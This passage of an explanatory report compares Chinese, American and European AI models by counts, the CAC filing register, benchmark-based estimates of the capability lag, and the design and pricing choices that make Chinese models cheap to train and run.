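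Europe's total is close to China's mainly because Europe started earlier. Europe and Central Asia had 127 models in 2018, while China had only 151 in 2022. China then added 698 in the next three years, or about 233 a year. Europe and Central Asia added 539 from 2018 to 2025, or 77 a year. If European growth was as steady as Stanford HAI describes, China has recently been adding models about three times as fast.

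Many of the models on this list are not foundation models. To be included, a model only has to be reliably documented, relevant to machine learning and trained. Epoch AI's database goes back to 1950, and in June 2026 only 1,801 of its 3,545 entries were language models developed since 2018. The regional totals also contain some double counting, since they add up to 3,685, more than the whole database held six months later. The region also extends beyond Europe. Stanford HAI appears to follow the World Bank's grouping, which includes Russia, Turkey and the Central Asian republics.

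In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted 3,755 large models worldwide and attributed 1,509, or 40 percent, to China, compared with China's 23 percent share of the regional totals in Epoch AI's data. The two world totals are similar, but they cannot consist of the same models, because the academy's count for China is almost twice Epoch AI's and dates from five months earlier. The academy may have counted different sizes of the same model separately, or included more models built for particular industries. Without a list of the 1,509 models, outsiders cannot tell how many a Chinese organization trained from scratch.

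### China's register of AI services

The fastest-growing figures come from the internet regulator, the CAC, and track filings rather than models. The filing requirement for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company applies through the regulator's local branch, and its application includes its own safety assessment of the service, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

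This procedure is separate from older ones for algorithms. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), rules from March 2022 require providers of influential recommendation algorithms to file them and carry out a safety assessment. Rules from January 2023 extended algorithm filing to software that generates text, speech, images or virtual people. A chatbot can fall under more than one set of rules, so adding totals from different registers would count some products twice.

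The table gives cumulative totals for filing and for registration, the lighter procedure for applications that call an already filed model.

| End of | Services that completed filing | Applications that completed registration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 924 | 573 |

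The figures for 2024 and 2025 follow from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which reports 446 new filings and 330 new registrations in 2025. The February totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The April totals are the February totals plus the 72 services and 49 applications that Digital Policy Alert reported for March and April.

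The published total for June 2026 is either 924 or 988 filings, depending on the source. The lower total fits the earlier data better because it implies 56 new filings in May and June, close to the 48 and 72 in the two preceding two-month periods. The higher total would require 120. Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025. In the first half of 2026, that pace fell to about 29 a month if the June total was 924, or rose to 40 if it was 988.

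In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on mobile phones had completed filing, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A feature built into a phone can thus count toward the total just as a large chatbot does.

The register includes services built on other companies' models and leaves out most new versions of a model. In 2025 there were about 15 new filings for every Chinese model on Epoch AI's list of notable models. Chinese officials and newspapers nevertheless often describe the filings as models. In December 2025 China Daily reported that more than 700 "large model products" had completed filing, and Beijing Municipal Government described the capital's filings, which numbered more than 200, as "large models".

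The register also cannot be used to compare China with Europe. Neither the EU nor the UK requires an equivalent filing for every public chatbot, so there is no European total to compare with 924. The Chinese register would not include a European company with no public service in China.

### Choosing a measure

The count of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP comes closest to a count of foundation models, because it leaves out most small and specialized systems and does not depend on how well known a model is. It still includes some large models with narrow uses, and its national totals have changed too much between versions to show a trend. The notable list is better for comparing influential recent models, as long as the reader knows how it counts DeepMind's models. China is well behind the United States and ahead of Europe in both counts.

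| Measure | Definition | China | Europe | UK | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | Models Epoch AI selected for performance, cost, use, citations or historical importance | 30 | 2 | 1 | Recent output of influential models |
| Notable models, 2025, with DeepMind counted as British | The same list, with all of Google's models credited to the UK | 30 | At most 14 | At most 13 | How much the UK's total depends on one laboratory |
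| Large-scale models, to about September 2025 | Models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train | About a quarter of the world total | 87 (EU and UK only) | 42 | How many organizations' training runs reached a moderate size |
| All documented models, to the end of 2025 | Every trained model in Epoch AI's database, including small and old ones | 849 | 666 (with Central Asia) | 229 | The breadth and history of model building |
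| Large models, July 2025 | Models counted by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 1,509 | No figure | No figure | The scale of Chinese activity on a broad definition |
| CAC filings, June 2026 | Public generative AI services that completed filing in China | 924 | No equivalent | No equivalent | Growth in the number of AI services on the Chinese market |

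## How capable are Chinese models, and how far behind the frontier are they?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are probably at least six or seven months behind the best publicly released American ones. Estimates published during the year range from about one to nine months, mainly because analysts use different tests and convert score gaps into time gaps in different ways.

### Arena: which answer do users prefer?

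Arena is a website where users type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo scores, which were first used to rank chess players. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report.

Only the difference between two Elo scores matters. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is

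1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to the formula, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56 percent of the time.

The same lead is sometimes given as 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage has no clear meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would lower the percentage to 1.6 without changing any of the expected win rates.

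Arena voters also choose the answer they prefer, which is not always the correct one. Most can judge the look of a web page, but few will notice an error in a long proof. If both models handle a request well, the vote may depend on style, so two models can have similar Arena scores even if one is much better at difficult tasks.

### CAISI: tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese and American models. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks from five domains and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

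| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 46% |
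| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

To combine such results, CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

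p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI's software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the successes and failures. Because the fit accounts for difficulty, a model's estimated capability does not fall just because it attempted harder tasks than another model did.

CAISI then converts the capabilities to a scale like Arena's, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

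The same gap looks much smaller on easy tasks. If DeepSeek's model solves a kind of task 90 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 99 percent. Strong models score in this range on the mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish them well.

#### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by DeepSeek's own figures, but closest to GPT-5 by CAISI's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were then about two months old, and GPT-5 was about eight months old. DeepSeek's individual scores may well be accurate, and CAISI reproduced the one for GPQA-Diamond. The two assessments differed largely because they used different benchmarks.

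V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks but was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's technical report featured none of those three, whereas CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

CAISI built PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Developers cannot train a model on its tasks, whereas questions and answers from public tests can end up in training data. Developers can also put extra effort into the skills that well-known tests measure.

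CAISI found a similar pattern in July. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

#### Objections to CAISI's tests

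Because PortBench is private, outsiders cannot check it for faulty tasks or find out whether its format happens to suit American models. CAISI weights each domain equally, so on these nine benchmarks alone, the three with large gaps would carry half the total weight. The July assessment had no abstract reasoning test, so its six-month lag for GLM-5.2 is not directly comparable with the eight-month lag for DeepSeek.

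Small choices in the setup can also change the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written. In the same assessment, CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure what they could do, but the public cannot use them in that form.

CAISI is not neutral, either. NIST, the government institute that houses it, describes CAISI as central to its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI." Officials also control when the results come out. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

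Epoch AI's capability index gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, slightly below GPT-5's 150. Like CAISI's result, that puts the model about eight months behind the frontier, so CAISI's result probably does not depend on political bias or on one private test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but it works with scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index, unlike a simple average, can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

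Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American, if Google DeepMind's models are counted as American. Chinese models have followed four to 14 months later, with an average lag of seven months.

A different comparison from Epoch AI gives a shorter lag. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) covers only the period since January 2026 and compares the best open models with the best closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In practice the two comparisons are close, because Chinese companies made the leading open models in those months.

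#### How can 8 points be four months?

Edwards and Emberson also found an average gap of 8 points, which seems too large for a lag of four months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. OpenAI took about eight and a half months to gain that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

However, the yearly trend is an average, and the frontier was rising faster at the time. It gained 8.65 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of about 20 points a year. At that pace, the frontier gains 8 points in 4.7 months.

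The frontier also moves in jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.0. The frontier had first passed that level five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro, and the best American model was 7.6 points ahead when Kimi K2.6 came out. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points. The lag was still five months, because it depends on when the frontier passed 151.0, not on how far it has risen since.

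These examples use Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 and give a lag of about five months instead of four. Epoch AI revises its scores as new results arrive, which may explain part of the remaining difference. For example, it scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 in the data for the open-model comparison and at 161.7 in September.

Measuring the lag in months can also exaggerate small differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 1.8 points less, but its lag was eight and a half months, compared with five for Kimi. The frontier had barely moved between August and November 2025, so a model just below GPT-5's level counted as three months further behind than one just above it. Estimates of "eight months" and "four months" therefore differ partly because analysts chose different Chinese models.

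On the same index, Europe's independent developers are well behind China's. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3.5 in late April 2026, and it scored 142.5. An Alibaba model had passed that level nine months earlier.

### July 2026: Kimi K3 comes close

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and it ranked first in the world on some tests, including Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it might be the biggest release of the year, according to WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026). The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an overreaction, like the one to DeepSeek's release in 2025.

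Kimi K3 did less well in Arena's general text ranking, where it placed ninth, up from 38th for its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

The research company Artificial Analysis combines several tests, many of them on coding and office tasks, in its Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 scored 57 points, third behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month earlier, according to the company, the best open Chinese models were 16 points behind Fable 5.

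Chinese models can also do well on private tests. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, in which models use thousands of private files to produce documents such as spreadsheets. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second, with an Elo score of 1,543 compared with 1,574 for Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, this means Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of comparisons. However, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task. The result suggests that how well Chinese models perform depends on the kind of task as well as on whether the test is public or private.

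In Moonshot AI's own results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or the ability to act as an agent. None tested very long inputs or cybersecurity, and few tested difficult mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier in cybersecurity.

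The estimated lag therefore depended heavily on the index. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Coding and agent tasks make up 58 percent of the first index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability, which seems fair. A company choosing a coding assistant had good reason to treat Kimi K3 as nearly level with the best American models, but China had not caught up in general ability.

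Epoch AI's September data support the longer estimate. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. The 90 percent range for that score is 154.7 to 159.7, which means Kimi K3 would have been about seven months behind at its release if the low end is right and about three months behind if the high end is.

All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the level a Chinese model has now. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match it around March 2027, 11 months later. The forward-looking lag is longer mainly because this comparison includes a model that Anthropic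 had not released to the public.

### November 2026: the gap widens

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Meta had models in between.

| Date in 2026 | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
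|---|---|---|---|
| June | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 44 (DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3; open models only) | 16 |
| July | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| Autumn, before Fable 5.2 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3; open models only) | 9 |
| Late November | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 18 |

The table exaggerates how quickly China fell behind, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests twice. The autumn figures come from version 4.3 of the index, described in an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code. On that version, Kimi K3 fell from 57 points to 44 and Claude Fable 5 from 60 to 50, although neither model had changed, so the gap between them grew from three points to six. New American models added the other three points of the nine-point gap.

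Artificial Analysis changed its method again before the late November figures, so November's 18-point gap can't be compared directly with July's three-point gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Estimating the lag in months from the new scores would require Artificial Analysis to score enough older American models with the same method.

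Still, part of the change was real. American companies released several stronger models after July, while some Chinese releases were late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributes the delays to limits on chips and distillation.

Estimates of the lag also depend on their date, because the lag grows between major Chinese releases. Kimi K3 was at least 4.4 months behind the frontier when Moonshot AI released it in July. On September 1, the date of Epoch AI's data, it was still the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index, but the frontier had passed its level almost six months earlier.

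Later estimates are consistent with this. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the lag behind the best model may be longer. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware thinks the lag could grow to nine months, the highest recent figure, if American companies succeed in restricting distillation.

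Mozilla estimated in September that open Chinese models were only four months behind. The later figures suggest the lag has grown since the summer but is still close to the seven-month average since 2023. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed China behind, despite repeated claims that it was catching up.

### Which Chinese developer is ahead?

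Moonshot AI had the strongest Chinese model in late November 2026, but no company has led for long. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek held the Chinese lead from December 2024 until July 2025, and over the following year the lead changed hands ten times among four companies.

The last column of the table gives each model's lag behind the frontier on its release date. The lower number is the time since the first frontier model that scored higher, and the upper number is the time since the last one that scored lower.

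| Date | New Chinese leader | Model | Score | Margin over previous Chinese best | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 144.8 | 2.8 | 3.3–3.8 |
| September 29, 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 0.2 | 5.5–6.0 |
| November 6, 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 1.1 | 6.7–7.2 |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 0.4 | 7.5–8.0 |
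| January 27, 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 1.8 | 5.7–7.6 |
| March 31, 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 | 1.2 | 7.8–9.7 |
| April 7, 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 1.5 | 4.6–6.0 |
| April 20, 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 0.2 | 5.0–6.4 |
| May 19, 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 2.6 | 5.2–6.0 |
| July 16, 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 3.8 | 4.4–5.3 |

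The exact number of changes of leader is uncertain, because the 90 percent ranges of the old and new leaders overlap in all ten cases. Three of the margins are below half a point, so a small revision to the scores could remove several changes from the list. CAISI's tests support one of the changes. They found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

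Kimi K3 had the largest margin of the ten, but Alibaba and DeepSeek came within about two points of it in less than a month. The next table compares each developer's best result in Epoch AI's September data with its best result on the autumn version of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Developer | Best model in Epoch AI's data | Epoch AI score (90% range) | Artificial Analysis score, autumn 2026 |
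|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 44 (Kimi K3) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 40 (Qwen3.8, open version) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 36 (same model) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 44 (GLM-5.3) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 (143.4–150.5) | No figure |

Moonshot AI is first or tied for first on both indexes. Z.ai ranks low on Epoch AI's index because its score there is for an older model, and it tied with Moonshot AI once Artificial Analysis tested GLM-5.3. Z.ai and Alibaba are therefore the closest challengers. DeepSeek is fourth, although it is the best known of these companies abroad, but its August update raised V4 Pro's score by six points in less than four months.

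MiniMax is the hardest to place because its rankings differ. In June its M3 model tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking of open models, one point above Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI put it three points below Kimi K2.6. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November and MiniMax presented M4 in early December, so the order may already have changed. Epoch AI's data also exclude models from ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi, any of which might belong among the leaders.

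## Why are Chinese models cheap to train and run?

Chinese developers keep costs down mainly by reducing the computation needed for each token. Their models run only a small part of the network, use only part of a long text at a time, store numbers in fewer bits and reuse earlier results. Thinner profit margins may also explain some of their lower prices. A low price per token does not guarantee a low price for a finished task. The best-known training-cost figure covers only the final training run.

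DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 and became the base model for R1, used early versions of most of these techniques. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M4 use more advanced versions.

### Running a small part of the network

A mixture of experts saves computation by running only a few of its experts for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes V4-Pro as having 61 layers, each with 384 experts that the router chooses from and one shared expert that always runs. The router selects six experts per token, so each layer uses seven of its 385. Each expert has about 66 million parameters, arranged in three grids of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers.

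- **All experts:** 385 × 61 × 66 million = 1.55 trillion parameters
- **Experts used for one token:** 7 × 61 × 66 million = 28 billion parameters

The rest of the network, mostly attention, adds about 21 billion parameters that run for every token. That brings the active total to 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion, or 3 percent. A conventional "dense" model of the same size would run all its parameters and need about 33 times as much arithmetic per token, in both training and use. That ratio overstates the saving at a given level of quality, because a dense model of that size would probably be more capable.

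V3 used 5.5 percent of its parameters per token. MiniMax M4, released in December 2026, uses 2.4 percent (66 billion of 2.74 trillion), according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Kimi K3 uses 3.7 percent, but it shrinks the data for each token to half the usual width before the selected experts process it, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. This roughly halves the arithmetic in each expert.

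One drawback of the design is that the experts are spread over many chips, which have to exchange data at every layer. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups, so the chips can calculate with one group while the data for the next is being sent. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

### Using less of a long text

In the standard design, the part of a model called attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. The chips also store intermediate results for every earlier token in a cache. For long texts, this cache takes up much of the chips' fast memory and limits how many users they can serve at once.

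DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer that shorten the text in different ways. With a million tokens of input, they work as follows in V4-Pro:

1. One kind of layer merges every four tokens into one entry, leaving about 250,000. A quick scoring step then picks the 1,024 most relevant entries, and full attention uses only those.
2. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough for full attention to use them all.
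3. Both kinds also use the 128 most recent tokens without merging them, because nearby words tend to matter most.

V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens is a tenth the size of its predecessor's and about 2 percent of what a common older design would need. The saving depends on the length of the input. With a short input, attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic per token than its predecessor because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion.

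Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 instead uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size rather than separate results for every token, so only the other 24 layers need a cache that grows with the text. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot says this makes K3 generate text up to 6.3 times as fast with a million tokens of input.

MiniMax adopted sparse attention, which uses only selected parts of the text, in its M3 model. According to MiniMax, M3 needs one-twentieth as much computation per token as M2 when the input is a million tokens long. M4 shrinks the cache by another factor of four and moves most of it from the accelerators' memory to solid-state drives, which are slower but much cheaper. MiniMax did this because fast memory was its scarcest resource.

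MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in Shanghai that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters M4's calculations and that the model's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, according to Global Times. The 55-fold figure is hard to interpret without a definition of efficiency. Mediasat gives more specific figures, reporting that the new attention mechanism processes input 4.48 times as fast as the old one and generates output eight times as fast.

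MiniMax also reports that M4 on a Huawei chip handles three times as many tokens per second as Kimi K3.1 on a more powerful Nvidia chip. Because both the model and the chip differ, the result is better evidence for M4's design than for Huawei's hardware.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Developers have traditionally stored each parameter in 16 bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic in 8 bits, and DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 store most of their experts' parameters in 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so in K3 each group of 32 parameters shares a scaling factor that adjusts those values to the group's range.

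Storing V4-Pro's 1.55 trillion expert parameters at 4 bits each instead of 16 reduces the memory they need from about 3.1 terabytes to about 0.8 terabytes. It can also speed up text generation, because the chips must read the active parameters from memory for each new token, and reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic.

DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient at it.

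Rounding numbers this coarsely can make a model less accurate. To limit the loss, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI simulate the rounding during post-training so that the parameters adjust to it. Moonshot keeps the attention layers, the shared experts and the part that processes images at higher precision.

### What the training-cost figures cover

The $5.576 million figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 technical report. The company multiplied the hours its chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

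| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is plausible because it implies a chip speed that large training runs often achieve. By the rule of thumb for training compute, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Each of DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips therefore averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated 16-bit speed.

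The total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data, because it covers only chip time. Nor does it include the cost of buying the machines. The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost more than $60 million.

Pre-training V4-Pro took about three times as much arithmetic as pre-training V3, so it would have cost roughly $16 million at the rental price of $2 an hour assumed for V3. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may have used different chips at a different price.

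Comparing DeepSeek's own models gives better evidence that training has become more efficient. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, a quarter fewer than V3. In DeepSeek's tests, the base version of V4-Flash still scored higher than the base version of V3.2, an updated V3, on 17 of 24 benchmarks, though it did worse on some mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek credits the model's design, better data and improved training methods.

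Moonshot AI claims that one change to how information passes between K3's layers raised training efficiency by about 25 percent and added less than 2 percent to the cost, according to SemiAnalysis' summary of the company's announcements.

Many Chinese laboratories use computing power, money and talent cautiously because they are so short of all three, says Grace Shao, an AI analyst quoted in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the answers of American models, as some American companies allege, which would have saved them part of the cost of producing training data.

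### Reusing cached input

Once a model is running, the largest savings often come from reusing earlier results when input is repeated. An AI agent fixing a program sends the model its instructions, the relevant files and a record of its earlier steps, and it sends nearly all of this again at the next step. If the operator stores the results from the first time, it has to process only the new part. The repeated text must be identical from the beginning because each token's results depend on everything before it, so a changed date in the first line would force the system to process the whole text again.

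Compressed attention makes storing results cheaper because each token takes up less space. The uncompressed results for recent tokens take up about eight times as much space as the compressed ones. DeepSeek can store them all, or save space by storing them only at intervals or recomputing them when needed.

DeepSeek published operating data for V4.1 Flash from the busy afternoon of December 1, 2026. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that the average request contained about 98,000 tokens and that 97.2 percent of the input was already in the cache. The chips therefore processed only about 2,700 new tokens per request on average. The data cover about two hours of one model's traffic, so the long-run average could differ.

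DeepSeek passes much of the benefit of caching on to its customers. It charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. When 97.2 percent of input tokens are cached, the average price is less than 0.05 yuan per million, about a twentieth of the price of new input.

DeepSeek does not necessarily lose money on cached input at that discount. The technology commentator 大G看科技 (2026) calculates in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* that one Huawei chip would earn 93.7 yuan an hour if all its input were new. With about 97 percent of the input cached, it could handle 35.7 times as much and earn 158.8 yuan. But 35.7 is 1 divided by 0.028, the share of new input, so the calculation assumes that cached input takes no time to process. It also appears to ignore the time needed to write answers, so the real gain must be smaller.

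### Price per token and price per task

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model with public benchmark results and a price per token similar to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini across all seven.

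The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved. Customers also pay for failed attempts, so these figures understate the cost per solved task for a model that fails more often. For example, if each attempt costs 36 cents and half fail, each solved task costs 72 cents.

CAISI's listed prices help explain why neither model was always cheaper. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but a fifth as much for cached input and 23 percent less for output. The table applies these prices to a job with 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. It also includes Kimi K3 and MiniMax M4 at their launch prices, and assumes that all four models use the same number of tokens.

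| Model and date of price | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Job with no cached input | Job with 90% cached | Job with 98% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $1.91 | $0.36 | $0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, May 2026 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.98 | $0.37 | $0.31 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $3.75 | $1.32 | $1.10 |
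| MiniMax M4, December 2026 | $0.80 | $0.05 | $3.10 | $0.96 | $0.28 | $0.22 |

When 90 percent of the input is cached, DeepSeek's model costs about 36 cents in total: 17.4 cents for new input, 1.3 cents for cached input and 17.4 cents for output. GPT-5.4 mini costs about 37 cents, made up of 7.5, 6.8 and 22.5 cents. DeepSeek is cheaper whenever more than about 89 percent of the input is cached. A company that sends a million tokens of new documents would pay almost twice as much for DeepSeek as for OpenAI, while one that runs a coding agent would probably pay less.

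The number of tokens matters just as much. When 98 percent of the input is cached, output makes up more than three quarters of DeepSeek's cost. If V4 Pro needed 76,000 output tokens for a task that GPT-5.4 mini completes in 50,000, its cost advantage would disappear.

Models that reason before answering can easily differ by that much, because customers usually pay for the reasoning as output. Developers can train these models to be brief. DeepSeek gave V4 three modes (no reasoning, high and maximum) by penalizing long answers to different degrees during reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 has low, high and maximum settings and defaults to maximum.

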